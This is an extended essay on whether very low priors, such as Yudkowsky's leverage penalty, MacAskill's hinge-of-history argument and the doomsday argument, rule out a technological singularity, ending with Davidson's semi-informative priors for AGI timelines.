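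Suppose you had a prior of one in 10^100 for something specific enough to write down in advance, and then met evidence of 10^10 to 1 in its favour. His rule of thumb is that you should re-examine both the prior and the evidence instead of calmly settling on one in 10^90. Someone with well-chosen priors should almost never meet evidence that strong for something that improbable, so it is more likely that you misjudged the evidence or the prior.

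The mugger replies that if a torn sky would change your mind, your credence can't be as low as you claim, and you should pay him now. He has a point, because your credence today should already allow for what you might see tomorrow. If you think there is one chance in a billion that the sky will open, and you would then give his story one chance in a thousand, your credence today should be at least one in a trillion. The expected number of lives saved is then at least a trillionth of a googolplex, which is easily worth five dollars.

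Yudkowsky refuses anyway. He admits this is incoherent but thinks a reasoner with limited computing power may be incoherent in this way. The mugger has to produce the evidence and can't just ask him to imagine it. He also admits that he hasn't fully specified the procedure. He doesn't explain how to choose the new prior, so someone could use his rule to drop any prior that became inconvenient.

Anyone who values lives without limit will find this difficulty hard to avoid. A credence that a century of evidence could raise to even odds must start at one in 10^(4×10^16) or higher. If a googolplex of lives is at stake, the expected gain is then still 10 raised to a power of almost exactly 10^100. So a prior high enough to let you learn from experience is also high enough for the mugger to exploit. People with bounded values escape this problem, and so does anyone whose stakes are only 10^80 lives.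 A prior of one in 10^80 keeps the expected gain down to one life, and 266 bits of evidence could still raise it to even odds.

Reasoning from imagined evidence, as the mugger does, is also a legitimate way to measure how strongly you believe something. According to Jaynes, I. J. Good, who later proposed the intelligence explosion, showed in 1950 how to do this by using probability theory backwards. You imagine evidence that would leave you completely unsure whether a claim was true, then work out your prior from the strength of that evidence.

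Suppose someone says the singularity has a probability of one in 10^80, but admits they would give it even odds if they saw machines design three generations of better machines without human help. If they think they would be a trillion times more likely to see this with a singularity under way than without one, their prior is about one in a trillion. If they really believed one in 10^80, they would still put the odds against a singularity at 10^68 to 1 after seeing all three generations.

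## Whether the leverage penalty rules out the singularity

The leverage penalty for the singularity is less severe than one in 10^80, because a great many people share whatever influence humans have over the distant future. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky applies the penalty to the universe as it appears to be, with no visible aliens and about 10^80 centuries of life to come if an intelligence explosion goes well. He assumes that about 10^11 humans will have lived before the explosion, none for much more than a century, and that together they determine what happens in the centuries after it.

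Hanson's limit was 100/N, where the 100 came from ten deciders times ten occasions. With all of early humanity as the deciders, the calculation goes like this:

1. There are 10^11 deciders.
2. The fate of each later century of life can depend on them on up to 10 occasions, so the 100 becomes 10^11 × 10 = 10^12.
3. The chance that a randomly chosen century of life belongs to such a group of deciders is at most 10^12 / 10^80 = 10^-68.
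4. A factor of ten is about 3.32 bits, so bringing this prior to even odds takes 68 × 3.32 = 226 bits of evidence.

Early humans live 10^11 of the 10^80 life-centuries, a share of 10^-69. The allowance for ten occasions multiplies this share by ten, which makes 10^-68 an upper limit.

Yudkowsky agrees that it would be terribly odd to find ourselves in this position, but he thinks each of us already has enough evidence to believe that we are in it.

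### The evidence of being an early human

You have a biological body, you live on the planet where your species evolved, and nobody has settled another star yet. If the universe will contain 10^80 centuries of life, only about 10^11 of them include experiences like these. To believe that you are an early human, you need 229 bits of evidence, which means your experiences must be about 10^69 times as likely if you are an early human as if you are somebody else. Yudkowsky thinks you can get that much evidence by looking around the room and consulting your memories, because almost nobody else in that universe would see or remember such things.

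A reader of the essay noticed that a linear leverage penalty is much like adding your address to the description of the world. Picking out one century of life from 10^80 takes 266 bits, and picking out a block of 10^11 centuries takes 229. Early humans are unusual in how much depends on them, but their block is no more improbable than any other of that size, and people in every block find out where they are by looking.

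Yudkowsky's general rule is that your picture of the universe must make your experiences at least as rare as your leverage. The amount of data you take in does not matter by itself. An hour of staring at a blank wall delivers gigabits to your brain, but if people in every era stare at blank walls, you learn very little from it about which era you are in.

You can use this evidence to work out who you are if the universe will be full of life, but not to work out whether it will be. If humanity dies out next century, everyone who ever lives is an early human, so your experiences are unsurprising. The doomsday argument is about whether that counts against a vast future, and it applies even if early humans have no leverage.

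Most of the improbability of helping to save the galaxies comes from being an early human in such a universe, so anyone who accepts that part should not find the rest incredible. Yudkowsky supposes that about 10^4 people in all of history make a major contribution to a project that does save the galaxies. The prior for being one of them is 10^4 / 10^80 = 10^-76, or 252 bits. Being an early human accounts for 229 of those bits, which leaves 23, about as much information as you get from hearing a stranger's name.

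He says that the experience of donating to such a project can supply the rest, as long as few people hallucinate making a donation. But that experience shows only that you are a donor, not that the project will succeed or that it would have failed without people like you. Critics of these projects doubt both. Their doubts may be justified, but they are about organisations and research plans and don't depend on the number of future lives. Yudkowsky himself thought it was probably a bad idea to apply his calculation to actual charities.

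### Lives that only look like ours

Our experiences are strong evidence that we are early humans only if very few other lives contain experiences like them. If a fraction f of the 10^80 later life-centuries do, there are f × 10^80 imitations and 10^11 originals. The two numbers are equal when f is 10^-69. If f is larger, most people who have such experiences are not early humans.

That threshold is very low. If there are 10^80 later life-centuries, one in 10^69 of them is 10^11, which is as many as in all of human history up to now. A civilisation that large would reach the threshold by re-creating our history once.

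Yudkowsky thinks 10^80 lives are too few for chance hallucinations to outnumber real early humans, and that seems right for experiences as long and coherent as a human life. Ancestor simulations are more of a problem. These are computer simulations that deliberately re-create people from the past in enough detail that they have experiences. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that experiences like yours occur in 10^20 of these simulations for every time they occur in reality. The table includes that case and three others.

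| Simulated lives for each real one | Share of all life-centuries | Credence that you are a real early human | Expected life-centuries at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | About 1 | 10^80 |
| 1 | 10^-69 | 1/2 | 5 × 10^79 |
| 10^20 | 10^-49 | 10^-20 | 10^60 |
| 10^63 | 10^-6 | 10^-63 | 10^17 |

With 10^20 simulated lives for each real one, you should be almost certain that you are in a simulation and that no vast future depends on you. But the expected stakes are still 10^60 life-centuries, or 10^49 for each of the 10^11 early humans. By expected value, that is ample reason to protect the distant future.

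Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016) examines what happens if the number of simulations grows with the size of the future. Suppose simulators always spend a millionth of their resources on lives like ours. Each real life then has 10^63 imitations in a future of 10^80 life-centuries, as in the last row of the table, and 10^83 in a future of 10^100. The expected stakes are 10^17 life-centuries in both cases, because your chance of being real falls as fast as the future grows. The size of the future cancels out, as it does under Hanson's penalty, but here that depends on a guess about how future civilisations will use their computers.

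The essay uses this to compare working for the far future with helping people and animals now. When the future is very large, the ratio of their expected values is approximately

T × D / F

where F is the share of all future experience that simulates planets at about our stage. D is a discount for how hard it is to have a lasting effect and to know whether it will be good. T is how much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience, which may be more intense than ours and easier to control. With rough guesses of T = 10^4, D = 10^-3 and F = 10^-6, the far future comes out ten million times as important. Without simulations, and with a future 10^30 times the size of the present, the same guesses would make it 10^31 times as important. If you think future experience matters no more than present experience, so that T is 1, helping now is better once simulators spend more than a thousandth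 of their resources on planets like ours.

The essay also derives the ratio without asking which of the lives is yours. Your simulated counterparts decide as you do, so you can think of yourself as choosing for all of them. In Yudkowsky's case, if they all work for the far future, only the real ones affect it, and 10^80 life-centuries are at stake. If they all help the people around them, they affect 10^20 worlds of 10^11 life-centuries each, for a total of 10^31. The far future is ahead by a factor of 10^49, the same ratio as between 10^60 expected life-centuries and the 10^11 of a single early humanity.

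How much weight any of this deserves depends on whether such simulations exist. Harris notes in *Summary*, an account of Teruji Thomas's paper *Simulation Expectation*, that the argument for being in a simulation is only as strong as the belief that simulated people greatly outnumber unsimulated people. But if you reason as though you were drawn at random from all lives, your experiences are themselves evidence for a universe with many ancestor simulations, because experiences like yours are far more common there. Yudkowsky mentions this question but treats it as separate from the leverage penalty.

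The possibility that we live in a simulation gives some reason to doubt that we will see a singularity. Simulating a civilisation with planet-sized computers would probably take a planet-sized computer, so simulators have a reason to stop before their subjects build such computers. Hanson also argues that if few simulations last through all of human history, a simulated world is more likely to end soon. But anybody who can run human history 10^20 times must have enormous computing power, and probably machines far more intelligent than we are. So this reason for doubt depends on something much like a singularity having already happened elsewhere.

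### What the penalty leaves alone

Even if we ignore the evidence and apply the full penalty of 10^-68, it applies only to the claim that people now alive decide a vast future. Hanson made this distinction in his original comment, which the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes. Others had proposed a low prior for states of the world in which many people get hurt. Hanson suggested instead that such states have a low correlation with what any random person claims to be able to bring about. Under his proposal, enormous events can be common as long as few people control them.

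The leverage penalty does not apply to AI that transforms the economy. If 10^11 people decide the fate of another 10^11, the upper limit on the probability is 10^12 / 10^11 = 10. Since a probability can't exceed 1 anyway, this limit rules nothing out.

If we count only people who actually live, AI that kills everyone and leaves the universe empty gets no penalty either, since only about 10^11 people would ever have lived. Yudkowsky also counts people who might have lived, so his penalty applies to the claim that we could have prevented the disaster and that 10^80 centuries of life would have followed. It doesn't apply to a disaster that nobody could have prevented, or to one that cut short a future no larger than the past.

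The penalty also doesn't apply to a vast future that nobody now can alter, because that involves no leverage. The less influence we have over the future, the smaller the penalty. If later generations will have nearly all the influence and we have one part in 10^20, then we decide the equivalent of 10^60 life-centuries, and the limit rises to 10^-48.

The next table uses example starting credences to show how little the penalty may change a person's credence in the singularity. The penalty multiplies the fourth credence by 10^-68, and the others then grow in proportion so that the total is still 1.

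| Outcome | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No singularity | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| A singularity, then no vast future | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| A singularity, then a vast future that nobody now can alter | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| A singularity, then a vast future that people now decide | 0.2 | 2.5 × 10^-69 |
| **Any singularity** | **0.6** | **0.5** |

This person accepts the penalty in full and still thinks a singularity is as likely as not. Someone persuaded by the doomsday argument might rule out every vast future, including one that nobody can alter, but the singularity would still have a probability of about 0.43. If humans might also settle the galaxies without a singularity, the penalty would remove some of the probability in the first row as well, so the singularity's probability would fall less or even rise.

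The penalty has a larger effect on people who think a singularity would almost certainly lead to a vast future that we decide. Suppose they give no singularity a credence of 0.4, a singularity with such a future 0.599, and every other kind of singularity 0.001. After the penalty, their credence in a singularity is about 1 in 400, a large fall, but one that nine bits of evidence would reverse. For their credence to fall to around 10^-68, they would have to give a probability of no more than about 10^-68 to a singularity that ends in extinction, stays on one planet or takes a course that nobody now can change. Most enthusiasts for the singularity have far less confidence than that in a detailed forecast.

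### Penalties steeper than linear

The evidence of being an early human is about as strong as it needs to be to overcome a linear penalty, so a steeper penalty would make the singularity very improbable again. With evidence of 10^69 to 1, the linear prior of 10^-68 becomes odds of about 10 to 1 in favour. If we raise the prior to the power 1.5, it falls to 10^-102, and the same evidence raises it only to 10^-33. If we square it, it falls to 10^-136, and the evidence raises it to 10^-67.

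Hanson's count can't justify squaring the penalty. Suppose you were sure, with one chance in a trillion of being wrong, that only early humans ever have experiences like an early human's. You should then be almost certain that you are an early human, because everyone with experiences like yours almost certainly is. Yet the evidence would have a likelihood ratio of about 10^92, so the squared prior, which counts the same address twice, would leave you with a credence of one in 10^44.

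*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a LessWrong post, uses imagined evidence, as Good did, to test whether people who claim a prior this low really hold it. The evidence comes from a magic coin that always lands heads if a vast future is possible and we can prevent its loss, and is fair otherwise. Each head doubles the odds that both conditions are true. Under the squared penalty, it would take 452 heads in a row to reach even odds. Someone who would reach even odds after 40 heads had a prior of about one in a trillion.

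Karnofsky gives the main independent reason for a steeper penalty. In his post for GiveWell, he says a threat to harm one person should carry more weight than a threat to harm 100, because the smaller threat is more plausible given a lifetime's experience of what actions achieve. This holds only if the probability falls faster than the number of victims rises.

Experience can support a steep decline in the prior within the range it covers. The LessWrong post considers a power law in which the chance that a million dollars will save at least X lives falls as X to the power −1.5, starting from 10 lives. The prior is then 1 in 1,000 for saving 1,000 lives and one in a million for saving 100,000. Neither prior is alarming, since most charities are obviously not trying to do so much good, and it takes little evidence to rule them out. But if the same curve continued to 10^80 lives, the prior would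 be below one in 10^118.

Nobody's experience shows that the curve continues that far. People mostly learn what their actions achieve from small, traceable effects, and nobody has seen an effect that lasted longer than a human lifetime. The post compares this with seeing a million white swans in the northern hemisphere. You could reasonably expect the first swan you see in the southern hemisphere to be white, but not with million-to-one confidence. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* favors Karnofsky's conclusion but raises a similar doubt about using everyday decisions to judge whether a mugger is a sorcerer from another dimension. The penalty it defends is in any case only linear.

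Another possible reason is that if there were a cheap way to do enormous good, somebody would have used it already, just as somebody would have picked up a $20 bill lying on the pavement. This is a fair reason to be suspicious of a neglected opportunity, but a weaker one if there is a good explanation for the neglect. The LessWrong post offers several for AI, including the lack of expert agreement and the number of academic fields the problem involves. In any case, the argument concerns what a donation can achieve and is not evidence about whether machines will surpass us.

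A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested a mathematical reason. For the expected number of people in the universe to be finite, the probability that there are exactly N must fall faster than 1/N², at least on average. The probability of N or more people then needs to fall only a little faster than 1/N, so this isn't a squared penalty. The condition also concerns how many people exist, and nobody has shown that the expected number must be finite.

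So people have offered independent reasons for a steeper penalty, but none of them supports one at anything like 10^80 lives. A penalty that did apply at that scale would also face an objection critics raised against Karnofsky's prior, that it predicts disaster or stagnation without any evidence. Carl Shulman, quoted in the LessWrong post, calls this the "charity doomsday argument", and asteroid tracking is an example. The post assumes that an impact big enough to wipe out humanity happens about once in a hundred million years, so the chance in any century is one in a million. Preventing it would save, in expectation, about 10^4 existing lives and a millionth of the future. Each $10,000 spent on the 100-million-dollar asteroid search therefore saved about one existing life and one part in 10^10 of the future.

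If the future contains 10^80 centuries of life, tracking asteroids did an extraordinary amount of good for the money. A steep enough prior gives almost no probability to any spending being that effective. Astronomers can check the orbits and accountants can check the cost, so anyone who holds such a prior has to deny that the future will be that large.

Karnofsky replies that his prior ranks actions and doesn't predict events. People who use a steep penalty to argue against the singularity can't say the same, because they are using the penalty to predict an event. They end up almost certain that humanity's future will be short or small, and the penalty gives them no reason to think machines won't be the cause.

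## The low prior on living at the most influential time

A related argument depends on how your influence would rank among everyone who ever lives, rather than on how many people you could affect, as a leverage penalty does. Only a few people can be among the most influential who ever live, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if we were. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that the next few centuries might be the "hinge of history", because humanity could either destroy itself in that time or go on to spread through the galaxy. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill argued against this idea, first in a forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), and then at greater length in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020).

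MacAskill uses his argument against a view he attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, that the first superintelligence, or whoever controls it, will determine the rest of the future. The people who influence that outcome would then be the most influential who ever live. MacAskill says that if you can't believe we are those people, you have to reject this view.

### One in a million trillion

MacAskill defines the influence of a time as the expected good that someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it. Influence in this sense depends partly on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way to know it, lived at what he calls a pivotal time but not an influential one. His version of the hinge hypothesis is that we are among the very most influential people out of an astronomical number who will ever live.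 He takes "very most influential" to mean the top million.

The prior comes from the self-sampling assumption, which is roughly that you should start by treating yourself as equally likely to be any of the people in each possible world. If a world contains n people, your prior chance of being among the m who rank highest on some trait is m/n. For example, if you live in Scotland and know nothing yet about your sense of humour, your chance of being one of the 100 funniest people there is 100 in 5.4 million.

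For influence, the calculation goes like this:

1. The Earth will stay habitable for about a billion years, or ten million centuries. A billion people per century makes 10^16 people.
2. The Milky Way has about 100 billion stars. If our descendants settle 0.1 per cent of them at the same density, there will be 10^8 × 10^16 = 10^24 people, or a trillion trillion.
3. The chance of being among the top million is 10^6 / 10^24 = 10^-18, or one in a million trillion.

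Bringing that prior to even odds would take 60 bits of evidence. If only a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior would be 1 in 100 million, which would take 27 bits.

### A coincidence that suggests a mistake

MacAskill agrees that evidence can overcome a very low prior. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is very unlikely, for example, but you can believe the order you see. He thinks the hinge hypothesis is more like dealing all 52 cards in perfect order. You would then suspect that nobody had shuffled the pack, since an unshuffled pack would quite likely be in perfect order. Similarly, he thinks that if you seem to be living at the hinge of history, you should suspect that you have reasoned badly.

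One reason for his suspicion is that people notice the events of their own time more easily than those of other times. Another is that anyone who wants the world to take extinction seriously has a motive to overstate the risk. In ancient China, the philosopher Li Si told the ruler of Qin that his chance to conquer the other states was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

The 2019 post estimates how strong the evidence could be. Suppose that people living at the real hinge of history would certainly have evidence that looks good, and that people in one out of every hundred ordinary centuries would too. The evidence then has a likelihood ratio of 100, or a little under 7 bits, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 only to about 1 in 1,000. MacAskill thinks one century in a hundred is a cautious figure, given how momentous the Reformation or the world wars must have seemed. In the later chapter,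 he concludes that our reasoning has probably gone wrong.

Jaynes put the same kind of limit on the telepathy report. A ratio of 100 may be about right for a general sense that history is at a turning point, but evidence about what machines can do needs a separate estimate.

### Has influence been growing?

MacAskill's second argument, which does not depend on a prior, is that people's influence has grown over the centuries, mainly because they know more. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves, thought slavery was natural and had never heard of most threats to human survival. We would rather such a person had saved money for us than tried to improve the distant future directly. If knowledge keeps growing, our descendants will be more influential than us, so we should save for them. At a return of 5 per cent a year, money grows 17,000-fold in 200 years.

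Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, finds several problems with this argument. It assumes that we are more influential than anyone before us, a claim that also deserves a low prior under the self-sampling assumption. MacAskill also leaves it unclear what counts as investing. If it means using resources for the sake of the distant future, then almost everything someone like MacAskill wants to do is investing. And a rise in the value of direct spending does not show that we should save, because the values of spending and investing could always have been equal, in which case they would be equally good today.

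The trend is also poor evidence against a singularity. It would end if a singularity settled the future for good, so extending it assumes that no such event is coming.

### When the future might be short

Mogensen's main objection is to the prior. MacAskill assumes a trillion trillion future people, but nobody knows how many there will be. Let N be the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or will live later. If you knew N, your prior for being among the million most influential of them would be 1/N. Since you don't, it should be the average of 1/N over the possible values of N, weighted by their probabilities. This is the expectation of 1/N, written E(1/N). It can be very different from 1/E(N), which you get by averaging the values of N first.

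Suppose N is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000,000. The average, E(N), is 500,005, almost all of it from the larger value, so 1/E(N) is about 1 in 500,000. But the average of 1/10 and 1/1,000,000 is about 1 in 20, almost all of it from the 1/10.

MacAskill seems to make this mistake in his 2019 post. He gives civilisation a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting a trillion years, calculates an expected lifespan of a million centuries, and infers a prior of 1 in a million that this century is the most influential. In March 2020 he corrected the post to say that the prior is 1/n if civilisation lasts n centuries.

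Mogensen supposes a 10 per cent chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last generation. N would then be 7,700, and that possibility alone adds 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the prior. This is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion, and about 16 bits of evidence would raise it to even odds.

MacAskill's figure is for a narrower claim, that we are among the most influential people *and* that a vast future follows. Mogensen objects that this definition builds in survival. For Parfit, the hinge of history is a time when humanity might not survive, so preventing extinction is especially urgent. But anyone who knew that we live at the hinge as MacAskill defines it would also know that humanity will not die out soon, and would have no reason to work on preventing extinction. Mogensen suggests requiring only that the *expected* number of future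 people is astronomical. That allows for early extinction, so the higher prior applies.

Mogensen is right that the definition changes the question, but his correction should do little to reassure people who hope for a long future. Nearly all of the 1 in 77,000 prior comes from the case in which we are the last generation. If a trillion trillion people follow us, the prior is still one in a million trillion. Suppose you accept these priors, then get overwhelming evidence that you are among the most influential people, and this evidence fits a short future and a long one equally well. You should then conclude, at odds of more than 10^13 to 1, that humanity is about to die out.

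### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument reaches a similar conclusion without any premise about influence. Suppose you think it equally likely that 200 billion people will ever live or that a trillion trillion will. About 100 billion have lived so far. A random person has an even chance of being among the first 100 billion if the total is 200 billion, but only one chance in 10^13 if it is a trillion trillion. You are in that group, so if you reason as a random person, the odds shift from even to 5 × 10^12 to 1 in favour of the smaller total, which amounts to about 42 bits of evidence.

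Someone who accepts this can also accept that the present century is decisive. They avoid the extraordinary coincidence of being so early in a vast future by denying that the future will be vast. They have no reason to reject the singularity, which might make the future short.

The best-known way to block the argument is to add the self-indication assumption, under which you multiply each world's prior by its population before you consider when you were born. The table shows how this affects the probabilities of the two worlds.

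| | 200 billion people | A trillion trillion people |
|---|---|---|
| Starting credence | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Self-sampling only:** after learning that you are early | Almost 1 | 2 × 10^-13 |
| **With self-indication:** before learning that you are early | 2 × 10^-13 | Almost 1 |
| **With self-indication:** after learning that you are early | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The extra weight on the large world exactly cancels the improbability of being early in it, so you end up with your original credences.

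Adding the self-indication assumption also undoes Mogensen's correction. If you weight each possible N by its size, the average of 1/N becomes exactly 1/E(N), because the N in the weight cancels the N in the fraction. MacAskill accepts the self-indication assumption, so he could keep a prior of about one in a million trillion despite a 10 per cent chance of imminent extinction. But that prior is for someone who does not yet know that they are early. Once they learn it, the chance of a long future returns to 90 per cent, leaving open how influential early people are likely to be if the future is long.

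Both assumptions have problems. Before anyone had done an experiment, the self-indication assumption would make you almost certain of a cosmological theory just because it predicts a trillion times as many people as its rival. The conclusions you draw from the self-sampling assumption depend on which class of observers you compare yourself with. If you include only people who live before anyone settles another star, the two worlds might contain similar numbers of such people, and the doomsday argument would lose its force.

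### Why early people might matter more

Suppose there will be 10^24 people, and there is a one in ten chance that the million most influential are all among the first 10^11. An early person's chance of being one of them is then 0.1 × 10^6 / 10^11, or one in a million. Raising that to even odds takes about 20 bits of evidence, compared with about 60 for someone picked at random from all 10^24 people. The other 40 bits come from knowing that you are early, which you can tell by looking around.

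Of the remaining 20 bits, 13 only pick out a million people from the 7.7 billion now alive, which has nothing to do with when you live. A forecast of the singularity depends on whether the million most influential people live now, not on whether you are one of them. If they all belong to one generation, and the chance that it is ours is in proportion to our share of the first 10^11 people, the probability that they are alive today is 0.1 × 7.7/100, or about 1 in 130.

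The one chance in ten is only an assumption, but there are reasons to expect early people to have unusual influence. The main one is that some events can happen only once. If humanity dies out, or if some group gains the power to maintain its values for ever (MacAskill calls this value lock-in), later generations never get the chance to decide. Having more people after you is a weaker reason, because, as MacAskill points out, the first person who ever lives has only about twice as many people ahead of her as the median person does.

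MacAskill himself offers other reasons to think our time is unusually influential. While everyone lives on one planet, a single disaster could reach them all, and one group can communicate with everybody else almost instantly. He thinks rapid economic growth is the strongest reason. Even at 2 per cent a year, 10,000 years of growth would require every atom in the galaxy to produce 10^19 times the world's present output. Growth like today's must therefore be a brief exception, and this period may be when people invent the technologies that decide the future.

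He concludes that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years. That removes most of the original 60 bits, since a few thousand years is only a few dozen centuries. He still doubts that this century is the decisive one, rather than one of the next few dozen. In the 2019 post, after considering such arguments, he put his credence in the hinge hypothesis between 0.1 and 1 per cent, though he called that range "very made-up and very unstable".

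The philosopher Toby Ord argued in a comment on the post that the prior should be higher for earlier centuries. He used Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a 1 in 2,002 chance of lock-in or extinction in the next century, because our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries without either. But modern centuries contain many more lives than ancient ones. Ord estimates that the next century amounts to about a twentieth of human history if you count lives instead of years, which raises the chance to about 1 in 20. A variant of the rule that he prefers gives 1 in 40.

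MacAskill replied that this rule gives absurd answers for other superlatives. The first person would have to give herself a 1/2 chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. The chances also don't add up to 1. For three people they come to 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 = 3/4, although one of the three must be the strongest. Ord answered that he would use the rule for events that prevent later ones, but not for strength when the total population is known. For such events, the chances can add up to less than 1 because a lock-in may never happen. MacAskill also objected that the answer depends on when you start counting. This objection is harder to answer, because starting from the first mammals or the industrial revolution would change the result a great deal.

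Still, Ord's prior can make a large difference even if you aren't sure it's right. If you give it a 10 per cent weight and give the rest to a prior of 1 in a million, the combined prior is about 1 in 200.

### The most important century

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky applies the argument from earliness to his own claim that there is a 15 to 30 per cent chance that this is the "most important century" in one sense or another. The claim comes from three estimates. He gives transformative AI about a two-thirds chance of arriving by 2100. If it arrives, he thinks there is at least an even chance that humans as we know them soon stop being the main force in world events, so the chance of both is about 30 per cent. If both happen, he thinks there is at least an even chance that whatever replaces humans can create a stable civilisation across the galaxy for billions of years, so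 the chance of all three is about 15 per cent.

He then looks for a prior that would make these figures seem absurd. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, it will span tens of millions of centuries, so a randomly chosen century has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of being the most important. But he thinks it reasonable to expect a galaxy-wide civilisation to begin within the next 100,000 years, or to give it a 10 per cent chance of beginning within the next 10,000. Spreading the first probability over 1,000 centuries, or the second over 100, gives each century about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important for starting that civilisation.

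Raising the probability from 1 in 1,000 to between 15 and 30 per cent multiplies the odds by roughly 180 to 430, which takes 7.5 to 9 bits of evidence. The table compares this with other starting points. Ord's figures are for a decisive event in the next century, which is a slightly different claim.

| Prior | Basis | Bits to reach 15% | Bits to reach 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | All centuries equally likely for billions of years | 20.8 | 22.0 |
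| 1 in 1,000 | Karnofsky's allowance for being early | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1 in 40 | Ord's preferred rule, counting lives | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 1 in 20 | Laplace's rule, counting lives | 1.7 | 3.0 |

Even the first row requires less evidence than a stranger provides by telling you his name. MacAskill's likelihood ratio of 100 would raise Karnofsky's prior of 1 in 1,000 to about 9 per cent, not far below the bottom of his range. You can't count rapid economic growth towards that ratio if you have already used it to choose the prior. Evidence about AI itself has to close the rest of the gap.

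Karnofsky also worries about any argument that would lead people to the same conclusion in every century. Presumably some people will live in the most important century, and a good method should not reliably convince them that they don't. This objection doesn't apply to a low prior that evidence can overcome, but it does apply to a rule that attributes all evidence of living in that century to bad reasoning.

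### MacAskill's later view

MacAskill has since moved towards the views of the people he was criticising. In a 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said he takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, with an intelligence explosion soon afterwards. He had been informally comparing people who assume that broad trends will continue and that our time is not special with people who reason from the details of how something works. He thought the second group had made better predictions about the coronavirus pandemic, solar power and progress in AI.

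He also gave a specific reason to think the coming decade is unusual. Investment in AI is growing from a tiny part of the economy to a large one, and that can happen only once.

These changes concern his claim that our reasoning has probably gone wrong, not the self-sampling assumption. If people who reason from details are more reliable than he thought, their arguments have a higher likelihood ratio. But his comparison is weak evidence that they are. He wished he had kept formal records, and he acknowledged that superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, do not share many of his current views. Getting the early months of a pandemic right is also very different from judging how much a century will matter to the rest of history.

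In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published in August 2025, MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. If the variance fell to zero in equal steps over ten million centuries, each century would account for one ten-millionth of the fall. His estimate for this century is more than three million times that.

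He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI taking control. In his summary of the paper, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, he lists possibilities including AI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power and widespread space settlement. He is not very confident that any of these will happen. His estimate would make this century pivotal, in the sense he once applied to the hunter-gatherer, but it does not commit him to the hinge hypothesis, because two thirds of the variance would remain for later centuries, and people in one of them might know much better what to do about it.

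## Priors for transformative AI that leave the stakes out

MacAskill and Karnofsky both asked how likely a given century is to be the most important one. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) forecast AI without asking how much depends on it. He estimated the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Such AGI would probably transform the economy, but it need not lead to a singularity.

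Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year usually given for the start of AI research. Once a year this person hears how much time, labour and computing power have gone into the field and whether anybody has built AGI yet, but nothing about what the machines can do. Davidson asks what this person should have believed by 2021.

### Counting failed years

After 64 years of failure to build AGI, up to the end of 2020, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20 per cent chance by the end of 2036.

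Davidson thinks this is too high, because the rule starts from an even chance of success in the first year. Someone who used it in 1956 would have been 91 per cent sure of AGI within ten years, or 99 per cent sure if they had counted months instead of years, although nothing about AI had changed.

His solution is to choose the starting chance separately. Let p be the chance you would have given the first year of research, and n the number of failed years since then. In the simplest version of his model, the chance of success in the next year is

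1 / (n + 1/p)

Laplace's rule is the case where p is 1/2. With p = 1/300 and 65 years of failure, the chance for the next year is 1/365. If that year fails too, the following one gets 1/366, and so on. The chance that the next 15 years all fail is

364/365 × 365/366 × … × 378/379 = 364/379

because everything in the middle cancels. That leaves 15/379, or about 4 per cent, for success in one of those years.

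A starting chance of 1/300 a year implies a one in four chance of success within a century and an even chance within 299 years. Someone who expected so long a wait would have little reason to change their estimate after 65 years of failure. Those years reduce a starting chance of 1/2 to 1/67, but they reduce 1/300 only to 1/365. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5 per cent must have thought, before the research began, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

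### Where the starting chance comes from

Davidson chose p by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to do. He most trusts the comparison with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he takes 1/300 as a conservative estimate of p and 1/50 as an optimistic one. He also compares AGI with notable mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians solve at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. He has the best data for this comparison, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

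He also checks that his method doesn't predict too many successes. He supposes that scientists are trying to build ten transformative technologies and expects, on average, fewer than 0.5 of them to succeed within ten years, which keeps p below 1/100.

Davidson's remaining comparison quantifies a mild form of the argument from stakes, the common objection that AGI is unrealistic because its impact would be so large. He assumes that two developments in history have transformed work and society on that scale, and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI can't be more probable than transformative developments in general, so p should be below 1/130.

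At that limit, the chance of AGI by 2036 is still almost 8 per cent. A large impact does count against a technology in this approach, because high-impact technologies have been rare. But the penalty is a little over seven bits for any given year, and it would be the same whether the future held 10^35 lives or 10^80.

Davidson calls all four comparisons fairly weak. He prefers values of p between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure, and says a reasonable estimate could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

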